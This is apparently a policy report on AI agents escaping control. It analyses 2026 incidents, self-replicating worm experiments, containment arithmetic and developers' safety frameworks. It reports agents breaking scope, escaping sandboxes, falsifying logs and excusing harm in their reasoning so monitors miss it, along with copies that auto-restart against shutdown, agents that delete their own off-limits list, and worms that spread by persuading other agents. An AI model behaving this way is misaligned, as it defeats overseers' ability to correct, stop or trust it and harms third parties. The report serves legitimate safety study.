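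IST places the incidents at level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control warnings because the behaviour had moved from tests into real systems and all of the cases showed the same warning sign, unauthorised resource acquisition. IST is most concerned about the British case, where it also found deception and manipulation.

Whether anyone lost control is a separate question. All of these agents depended on models that their operators could switch off, and none left behind a copy of its model that could keep working on its own, like the ten stray copies in the running example. OpenAI came closest to losing control. On 19 July, agents regained administrator rights over parts of its research systems using material that earlier agents had left there, and it took OpenAI until 23 July to shut down all work on that family of models.

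### Over-obedience, a scope error or a broken rule

Over-obedience, scope errors and rule-breaking look identical to the victim. An over-obedient agent does what its operator asked but goes further than the operator wanted, and no rule prohibits this. An agent makes a scope error if it intends to stay within a limit but mistakes a stranger's machine for a permitted one. It breaks a rule if it recognises that a limit applies and crosses it anyway.

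One way to tell them apart is to rerun the model from the moment before the harm with one thing changed. If the agent stops once it is told whose machine it has reached, the original attack was probably a scope error. If it stops only when given a clear prohibition, the instructions were incomplete and the agent was over-obedient. If it has both the facts and the prohibition and still goes ahead, it is breaking a rule.

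Anthropic did this with three of its incidents. Adding a record that the business had existed for years barely changed how often Opus 4.7 went on engaging with the site (67% of replays, compared with 69% before), because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, most of it only reading, and a firm order from the operator cut it to zero. The behaviour looks mainly like over-obedience, combined with a careless assumption about permission. The model's answer was yes 75% of the time when it was asked whether it had authorisation, but when it was asked who had granted it, the answer was always that nobody had.

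Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Anthropic replayed the point just before it committed to publishing the booby-trapped software. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went on acting outside the test about 45% of the time either way. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing by the original route. This is some evidence of a scope error, although the model made little effort to check and, once online, never ran a systematic test of whether its surroundings were real.

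Prohibitions became less effective on Mythos 5 as it kept working. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The rule was the same in both cases, so whether the model obeyed depended in good part on its tendency to continue what it had been doing.

The OpenAI agents are the best example of rule-breaking among the large incidents, because so many of them recorded that the attack was out of scope. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this by replay, since the company had cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers. IST mentions a smaller case that needs less interpretation. An OpenAI model had explicit instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its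 sandbox so it could post them publicly on GitHub.

All of this relies heavily on the chain of thought, which is better evidence for some conclusions than for others. It is hard to see why an agent would make up a statement that an attack is out of scope and then join it, since the statement counts against the agent. But a statement that its surroundings are simulated excuses what it is about to do, so it may be either the reason for the act or a justification for it. Anthropic found reasons to suspect that it was a justification. Mythos 5 rated only about 1% of the evidence it encountered as a sign of the real internet, while fresh copies of the same model, looking at each item separately, rated 79% of it that way. The model also admitted possible harm about twice as often when it was promised that its operators would not read the answer. Tools that look for concepts inside the network found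 weak signs of doubts it had not expressed.

An excuse in a model's chain of thought can mislead whoever checks it. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only what the model had done. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry, because they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

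Records of actions can be wrong too. In about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts, agents had made the log show a command or result that differed from the real one. The investigators found only small experiments meant to fool the scorer, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

A log also records only one of the ways a run could have gone. In July Anthropic credited the research model with stopping when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A court could reasonably say that the agent stopped in this run, but a developer would very likely be wrong to conclude that the model reliably stops in such situations.

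Investigators of the extortion group would have one advantage over those who studied the OpenAI agents, because anyone can run the group's open-weight model. Police who seized the group's logs could replay the moment when the agent left the target company, once with a clearer order and once with a clearer label on the supplier's server. They would need to start from the text in the model's context at that moment, which may differ from the group's original instructions if the software had replaced older text with a summary. In the Mythos 5 run, the second such summary alone raised the share of answers that acknowledged a real-world impact from almost nothing to about 40%.

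## Whether anyone can still stop it: the experiments

The extortion group's ten stray copies carry their own model, unlike the agents in the incidents of summer 2026. Two laboratory studies published in May and June 2026 provide the best evidence on whether anyone could stop such copies.

### Breaking in and leaving a working copy

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave an agent one instruction and no further help. It had to break into a server through a badly protected web application, copy a model and the agent software onto the server, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

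Agents running on open-weight models copied their own model. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are hosted models, copied the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
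| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The success rates that Air and colleagues highlight exclude runs in which the model refused. This makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused 56% of the time. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but an extortion group would also care how many times it has to ask before the model complies.

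Refusals were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never in 114 runs against the second, and 78% against the third. Air and colleagues found that describing the task differently could get around refusals. A gang that runs its own model can also keep trying, or retrain the model not to refuse, so refusals would probably delay the gang more than stop it.

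Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run that they didn't refuse, but left a working copy in only 6% and 16% of those runs. Opus 4.6 reached 81%, nine months after the release of Opus 4. The older models struggled to move a very large file and get a model to run on an unfamiliar machine, but newer models quickly got better at this.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The three break-ins and installations took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

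The chain shows that such a spread is possible, but not that it is reliable. If each hop worked a third of the time, as the first one did for this model in the main tests, about one chain in 27 would complete three hops on the first attempt. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate without refusals fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

The targets were also easy to break into. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the web application held login details for the whole server, which real applications rarely do. The agent had the name of its target, so it never had to search for one. Every target had the expensive chips that a capable model needs.

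### Spreading through a whole network

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested a worm on a network more like a company's. The sealed network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices such as a printer and a camera. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. The researchers ran the test 15 times, for seven days each time.

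On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. The paper puts the share of the network exploited at 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities, so the counts are safer to use.

Only 44% of the attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, but when one copy of the worm failed, another could try the same machine later in a different way. The worm also used published security information to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training had ended. Repairing the single flaw that many older worms used was enough to stop them, but repairing one flaw would not have stopped this worm.

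The worm was slow, however. It needed hundreds of model responses for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. Defenders would have had much more time than they had against NotPetya, although Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and better models to shorten that time.

The main runs are weaker evidence on whether anyone could have stopped the worm. The researchers didn't have enough GPUs for the five machines that were supposed to have them, so each copy passed its requests back through its parents to the first machine, which sent them on to a shared pool of model servers. Switching off that pool would have ended the attack.

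In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent real GPUs and administrator passwords for the five machines. It set up a model server and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. The Toronto study therefore showed that an agent could spread widely and be self-sufficient, but in different experiments. The Palisade chain combined the two in one run, though with only three targets.

Page (2026) reports in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that outside experts disagreed about how alarming the result was. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can hide. That seems right, since Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would have helped the worm avoid detection.

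### When a stop misses one copy

The most useful evidence on stopping a worm comes from a run in which the Toronto researchers accidentally included the test network's administrator passwords with the worm. The passwords let it spread very quickly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the agents down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of infections.

Guan and colleagues left this run out of their averages because of the passwords, but it still shows how a recall can fail. They had built the worm, had full access to all 33 machines and knew where to look, yet they overlooked a copy. The extortion group would have to look for its ten copies on other people's computers.

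In two runs, an agent set its copy to restart automatically if somebody shut it down. The researchers had not asked for this, and they suspect that the agent inferred it from the general aim of keeping a copy running.

The researchers had put some machines off limits by listing them in the worm's own code, but on several occasions an agent found the list and removed the address it was about to attack. This is close to the version of the running example in which the agent disobeys, except that the limit was a software setting and not an order to the model. The researchers had also placed a second barrier outside the virtual machines, where the agents could not reach it, and it never failed.

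An operator's instructions can also cause the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, told agents to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. The agents already had access to the computers and did not need to hack anything. In seven of 21 model set-ups, some agents escaped the shutdowns by starting a separate copy of the service elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of runs. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 models copied themselves in tests at Fudan University when told to avoid being killed.

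Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the agents were arguably doing what they had been told. But that is also a problem for an extortion group, because an agent told to keep going whatever happens may later ignore the group's own command to stop.

### How many copies must be stopped

A simple calculation shows how complete a stop has to be. Suppose that each copy makes *R* new copies, and that people stop a share *s* of those before they can copy themselves in turn. Each copy then leaves, on average,

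*R* × (1 − *s*)

successors that go on spreading. The spread shrinks only if this number is below 1, which means that *s* must be greater than 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is 2, people have to stop more than half of the new copies. If *R* is 3, they have to stop more than two thirds, and if it is 10, more than 90%.

Near the threshold, a small change in the share of new copies stopped can determine whether the number of active copies grows or shrinks. If a generation has 40 copies with *R* = 2 and people stop 60% of the new copies each time, the next three generations have about 32, 26 and 20 active copies. If they stop 40%, the next three have about 48, 58 and 69.

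The Toronto averages suggest an *R* of very roughly 1.5, since one starting copy led to 20.4 infections over about five generations. At that rate, people would have had to stop more than a third of the new copies to make the worm die out. But the estimate comes from a small network in which every machine was vulnerable and nobody was defending, and the worm was running out of new machines towards the end.

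If defenders remove 90% of the copies in a single sweep and then do nothing, instead of applying steady pressure, the remaining tenth has to double about 3.3 times to return to the original number (because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10). Removing 99% adds only another 3.3 doublings.

How long that takes depends on how fast the worm spreads. In the running example, the number of copies doubled about every 13.5 hours, so a 90% sweep would gain the defenders roughly 45 hours. If every copy in a spread like Palisade's made another copy every 54 minutes, the worm would recover in about three hours. Both estimates assume that the worm keeps doubling at the same pace, but real growth slows as targets run out. Even in the Toronto network, the number of infected machines rose at a fairly steady rate at first and did not double at regular intervals.

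Luck also matters when few copies are left. If the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two, a single survivor's line dies out by itself about 20% of the time. With ten survivors, this practically never happens.

The calculation treats *s* as the same for every copy, which may be badly wrong. The extortion group's stop command reached 30 of 40 copies. If the other ten were only offline, sending the command again would probably reach most of them. Repeatedly stopping three quarters of the new copies would be enough to end a spread with *R* = 2. But if the ten have a faulty command channel, their own copies will probably inherit the fault, and the group could send the command repeatedly without stopping any of them. Before relying on a second attempt, the group would need to know why the first one missed ten copies.

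### A worm that copies no model

Some worms can spread between agents without installing a model anywhere. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested one on OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which people run their own agents. An infected agent persuades another to save the worm's instructions in its own settings, and the second agent then passes them on. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the model. It passed through as many as five agents in a row.

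The worm runs on agents that other people have already set up, so there are no stray models to find. Each owner can still switch off their agent or clean its settings if they realise something is wrong. Running the agents' tools in an isolated environment cut the success rate to zero. OpenClaw already offers this setting, but none of the 82 published configuration files the researchers could read had it switched on.

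Zhang and colleagues also simulated a population of 40,000 agents. They assumed each agent meets five others per cycle, which gave 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle. Even when owners cleaned half the infected agents every cycle, 37% to 58% of the population stayed infected.

This looks worse than the simple calculation, in which stopping half of the copies would at least hold a spread with *R* = 2 steady. The difference arises because an infected agent in the simulation keeps infecting others until somebody cleans it, and it can then catch the worm again. Stopping a copy before it spreads therefore helps much more than removing it afterwards.

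The percentages depend on the assumption of five contacts, which the researchers chose and did not measure. The researchers expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly than in their laboratory tests, because people may notice odd requests and other messages compete for an agent's attention.

### When the operator or the developer has lost control

An operator has lost control of any copy it cannot stop, even if there is only one. The calculation shows whether the number of such copies is growing. Who can still intervene depends largely on where the model runs.

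| Where the copies' model runs | The developer has lost control when | The operator has lost control when |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's or a provider's servers (hosted) | It cannot find or block all the accounts that the copies use | Its stop command fails and it cannot get the provider to cut the copies off |
| On the attacked machines (open-weight) | It has published the weights | Some copies ignore or never receive its stop command, and it has no other way to shut them down |

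With a hosted model, how fast the agent spreads hardly matters, because closing the right accounts stops every copy. Stopping it depends on how soon somebody notices, which was OpenAI's problem in July, and on whether the agent has found other accounts to use.

The Palisade results show a gap in this protection. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed copies of Qwen, which needs no provider. Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut off the agent that did the hacking, but the Qwen copies would have kept running. The researchers had ordered the agents to install Qwen, so this is not evidence that hosted agents tend to do it by themselves, but a criminal could give the same order. An attack that starts on a hosted model is therefore easy to stop only until the agent installs one that needs no provider.

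When an agent runs on an open-weight model, its operator may be the only person with a command to stop it. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at AI companies would not have stopped their worm. Air and colleagues describe an escaped agent's copies as a growing population with "no single off switch".

In the running example, the loss of control is growing if each of the ten stray copies makes more than one new copy that survives long enough to spread. It is shrinking if the owners of infected machines find the copies and switch off their machines faster than that. The owners can do this without a single off switch, even though the group itself can do nothing.

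### What the tests leave unknown about the open internet

Nobody has measured *R* on the open internet, and releasing a worm to do so would be a crime. *R* depends on how many machines a copy can try before somebody stops it, what share of them it can break into and run the model on, and how often the installation works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy tries 100 machines, that one in 100 is vulnerable and powerful enough, and that installation works a third of the time. *R* is then about 0.33, and the worm dies out. At those rates, a copy would have to try 300 machines to replace itself.

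The laboratory studies provide little evidence about the first three of these numbers, because the researchers supplied vulnerable targets. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that the agent can reach and hack and that have GPUs. Only a small share of internet servers have suitable chips.

An AI worm can get around the shortage of chips. In the Toronto design, a copy on a printer or an ordinary server can send its requests to an infected machine with a GPU. That lets the worm reach many more devices, but defenders only need to find the machines with GPUs, because the other copies can't work without them. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer Anthropic study in which a program divided itself among 15 Android TV boxes and used a little computing power from each. Mousicos also writes that Anthropic regards AI worms as "months away".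 If a capable model can run well on such devices, a worm could use many more machines as hosts than those with GPUs.

The other large unknown is active defence, because neither study had security staff or software trying to stop the agent. Copying a model means moving a very large file and then running a chip hard. Defenders could notice this, though companies that work with AI do both every day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. By then, even the slow Toronto worm would have had control of half its network. But the ten-day figure covers intruders who try to stay hidden. The Toronto worm did not, so a company might have caught it sooner, though a criminal version would probably be quieter.

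The success rates are also likely out of date. Developers have released stronger models since both studies, and neither team trained a model specially for the task. Newer agents would probably do better on targets as easy as these. How they would do against a well-defended company is still unknown, and that matters more for the six firms in the running example.

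## Which company thresholds it crosses: cyber uplift or self-replication

AI developers also test how well their models can hack, and try to do so before release. Their safety frameworks set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. The extortion group's agent has two abilities that such a threshold might cover. It gives the group *cyber uplift*, extra ability to attack computer systems, and it copies itself. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic both had thresholds that replication could trigger. Both companies have since demoted replication, so the running example is now mainly a hacking case.

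### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets the company's rules for when a model needs special protection. It tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that open a new route with no ready precedent.

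In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Either of these abilities is enough:

- automating whole attacks against "reasonably hardened" targets;
- automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

Critical also has two alternatives:

- finding zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) of every severity in many hardened critical systems, and building working exploits for them, without human help;
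- devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

The extortion group named a company and told the agent to spread, and the agent did the rest for three days, which is close to a fully automated attack. Whether this meets OpenAI's High threshold depends on how well the seven firms had protected their machines, because the threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, a term OpenAI does not define. If the agent got in through leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw, as the Rhysida attacker mostly did, the 40 infected machines are weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

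*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It adds that AI might make human hackers far more capable before it automates their work, and that a threshold based on automation could miss that stage. The Rhysida attacker's partly automated operation would be an early example of that stage.

The running example probably falls short of Critical. "Spread inside this company" is a broad goal, but the route is not new, since NotPetya spread between offices through shared connections in 2017. Investigators would still have to work out how the agent entered each machine, because a break-in that uses a zero-day can look much the same to the victim as one that uses a stolen password.

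OpenAI bases these thresholds on the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya cyberattack, which caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage, would not qualify. The model in the running example could still have reached High, because OpenAI rates what a model *could* do in the hands of a capable attacker, and a small incident can be evidence of that capability. OpenAI's testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

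### Why the copying hardly counts

OpenAI keeps another list, called research categories, for abilities that worry it but do not meet its criteria for tracking. Two of them are relevant to the running example.

*Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a High-level cyberattack. An agent that works alone for three days has at least a good part of this ability. If a model with long-range autonomy has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI's listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

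*Autonomous replication and adaptation* sounds like a much better match, but the last clause of its definition rules the example out.

| Part of OpenAI's definition | The running example |
|---|---|
| Survive | Ten copies are still running, though perhaps nobody has looked for them |
| Replicate | Yes |
| Resist shutdown | Not shown, because the stop command never reached the ten copies |
| Acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations | Yes, by taking over other people's machines |
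| Commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm | Illegal, but far below severe harm |
| Do so on instruction or on its own initiative | Yes, on instruction |
| Do so without using an ability tracked in another category | **No, because it spreads by hacking** |

The clause about instruction covers a model that copies itself because a criminal told it to as well as one that does so without being told to, so it applies whether the case is misuse or misalignment.

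The exclusion in the last row moves the example to the cyber category. The replication category still covers agents that spread in other ways, such as by renting servers with the proceeds of fraud. METR's original threat model included such agents.

The exclusion sensibly stops OpenAI from counting one ability twice, but it may leave a gap. The cyber category covers help with any offensive operation, including easy ones. A mediocre hacking model that spreads through badly protected machines might fall below High in that category, and the exclusion would keep it out of the replication category too. Palisade's chain of three break-ins on deliberately weak servers shows that such a case is at least possible. On a more generous reading, the exclusion applies only when the hacking ability has itself reached High, but OpenAI's wording leaves both readings open.

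### Separate safeguards for criminals and disobedient models

OpenAI plans for two main ways a dangerous ability can lead to harm. A malicious user may exploit it, or a misaligned model may cause harm by itself. The company therefore has to show that it has dealt with both misuse and misalignment, but it doesn't have to choose between them in advance.

Against malicious users, it can argue that the model refuses harmful requests even when people try to trick it, that monitoring catches offenders before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, it can rely on one or more of five arguments:

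- the model can't carry out the harmful task alone;
- it has good values and applies them in new situations;
- it follows instructions, "even when vague", and those instructions rule out severe harm;
- people and other AI systems watch what it does and can stop it;
- it lacks the permissions or connections it would need.

When each set of safeguards is due depends on the rating.

| Cyber rating | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
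|---|---|---|
| High | Before release outside the company | Before large-scale use inside the company |
| Critical | During development as well | During development as well |

Cybersecurity is the only tracked category in which the High row lists safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI includes them because a model that can hack and act alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes and monitors, which would weaken its defences against every other risk.

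That describes the break-in of July 2026 fairly well, but the High rule might not have applied to it. The agents were being tested, and it is debatable whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new type of monitoring OpenAI has since adopted was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company that underestimates a model may find out too late that it has crossed a threshold, in which case the threshold offers little protection.

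If the extortion group had used a hosted OpenAI model, the safeguards against malicious users would have been the main obstacle, since the model might have refused and OpenAI might have closed the account. Those safeguards restrict an authorised tester less, because OpenAI deliberately gives trusted security professionals wider access. If the tester's agent targets the six outside firms, those firms depend on the safeguards against misalignment.

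How much those would help depends on why the agent left the target. If the order was vague, or the agent ignored a clear one, the model has failed OpenAI's test of following instructions. If the list of permitted addresses was wrong, the model followed its instructions, and a monitor that compared its actions with that list would not detect a problem.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

Until August 2026, OpenAI had rated no model above High for cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

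Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its training data may have included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

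OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real, hardened software without giving it any ideas or guidance. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in an operating system and used one to take full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

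Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's test environments, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the top class. Those failures count against a rating that requires success against hardened systems, although OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently. The detailed public evidence covers only one browser and one operating system, so whether Astra can succeed against "many" hardened systems is partly a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

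OpenAI also describes dangers close to the running example. One of its three catastrophic scenarios for malicious users is a "wormable" exploit against widely used software, meaning one that a worm could use to spread. So self-spreading attacks are still on OpenAI's list, as something a hacker might build with the model. OpenAI also covers harm that the model starts by itself, which includes acting against a live outside target without explicit authorisation from a trusted user. The extortion group's attack belongs to the malicious-user pathway, while a tester's agent that disobeyed its orders and entered six strangers' networks belongs to the pathway for harm the model starts itself.

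Astra did well in OpenAI's tests of both kinds of safeguard. It refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging but narrow, because OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face break-in and acknowledges that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

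The company has also added a monitor that reads Astra's chain of thought and actions and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may do some harm before the monitor stops it. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a Critical cyber rating means that the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI describes only a partial halt. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and held back a large training run until 28 August. It then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra.

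OpenAI may be right about that, but outsiders can't easily check. The framework's appendix gives example safeguards only for the High standard. The system card describes Astra's protections, but there is no published Critical standard to compare them with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes even the High standard for leaving it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

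### The promised rewrite

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Constantin, the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

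OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Its September documents on Astra repeat version 2's definition of Critical almost word for word, so OpenAI applied the old thresholds. Nobody outside the company yet knows whether the new version will treat replication differently.

OpenAI's practice has since changed. Constantin describes monitoring that samples every token (a small piece of text) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That closes part of the gap in the High rule, which did not clearly cover training. A company can drop a practice more quietly than a written rule, so adding the requirement to the framework could make it permanent.

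### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers these dangers, and explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The newer document sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. The running example still wouldn't meet that threshold, though NotPetya easily would have. The document also makes loss of control a separate category, with three tiers that can be compared with those for cyberattacks.

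| Tier | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help that matches public resources, or material technical help with known methods | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Substantial uplift for small organisations; otherwise much like High | Roughly matches a human expert on long tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
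| 3 | The same as Critical | Beats the best experts at most complex projects; monitors can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

The extortion group is a small organisation, and its agent automated most of an attack on seven firms, so tier 2 for cyberattacks seems about right if the firms had decent defences. The same agent has shown little beyond tier 1 on the loss-of-control scale. It may be a very good hacker, but nothing in the example suggests that it hid from anyone. The ten copies that nobody can recall don't change the tier, because the scale measures how well a model could escape control, not whether anyone has lost control of it.

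Replication comes up briefly at tier 3, where one of OpenAI's examples is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". The group's agent took over machines, but there is no sign that anyone was trying to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially.

OpenAI's definition, given above the tiers, is broader than the tiers themselves. Like the EU's Code of Practice, it covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also mentions a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

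That list of crimes does not include breaking into a computer. An agent that entered 25 outside machines and did nothing else would not have committed any of the four. If it copied the firms' files, it might have committed theft, and if it locked them and demanded money, it would probably have committed extortion. It is also unclear how much the agent must decide for itself before its conduct is "autonomous". The group ordered an attack on one company, so the case for autonomy is stronger for the attacks on the six firms it never named.

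OpenAI's definition seems to cover the running example for a simpler reason. The stop command failed, and the group can't direct or shut down ten copies, whether or not the agent has committed a crime. The agent still rates low on OpenAI's tiers.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has changed its position on replication more visibly than OpenAI has. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, made early signs of autonomous replication a reason to apply stricter safeguards. When the company tested its Claude 3 models under that policy, one task was to write a simple worm that used a language model and could spread to weakly defended machines. The agent in the running example would have closely matched the behavior those tests were looking for.

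Version 2, in October 2024, turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic had to test the model further and speed up its preparations. The checkpoint also covered a more general ability, doing software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, so an agent could reach it without ever copying itself. Version 3, in 2026, removed replication from the thresholds.

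Anthropic did not replace it with a cyber threshold in version 2. The policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no fixed level that would trigger stricter safeguards. Under that version, the group's agent would have caused considerable concern and led to some extra testing, but neither its hacking nor its copying would have crossed a formal threshold.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of themselves on rented hardware. It had another for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. The second would have suited the running example well, because it did not require a model to be able to attack well-defended targets.

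The September 2025 version has neither. A model reaches its cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale, which 40 infected machines can't show. The version also has two misalignment levels based on "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the lower one when it understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that the company can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. It reaches the higher one when this remains true even if an automated monitor reads its chain of thought. Under these levels, an agent would be a warning sign if it ignored a clear order and hid this from the group, but not if it merely followed vague orders.

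### The argument over demoting replication

OpenAI did not make replication and long-range autonomy tracked categories because it found that their threat models were not yet mature enough for that level of scrutiny. It considered them worth more research and said they might qualify later. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

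A more general argument for the change is also available, which is that copying does little damage by itself. A thousand copies of a model that can't hack, deceive or build weapons would mostly just use electricity. If a company already has thresholds for the harmful abilities, adding one for copying may create paperwork without improving safety much. Self-replication is also harder to call new because computer worms have been spreading without AI since 1988.

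Some of these points have weakened since April 2025. The Palisade and Toronto experiments show that researchers can measure replication, at least against easy targets. Harm from a population of copies with no single off switch could also reasonably count as hard to remedy. OpenAI's best remaining defence is severity, because nobody has shown a plausible path from an AI worm to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But that threshold is so high that a repeat of NotPetya would not meet it.

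Copying also affects the response, which the claim that it adds little harm doesn't account for. Two equally skilled agents would get the same cyber rating even if one worked from a single rented server and the other left a working model on every machine it entered, but only the second could produce the group's ten stray copies.

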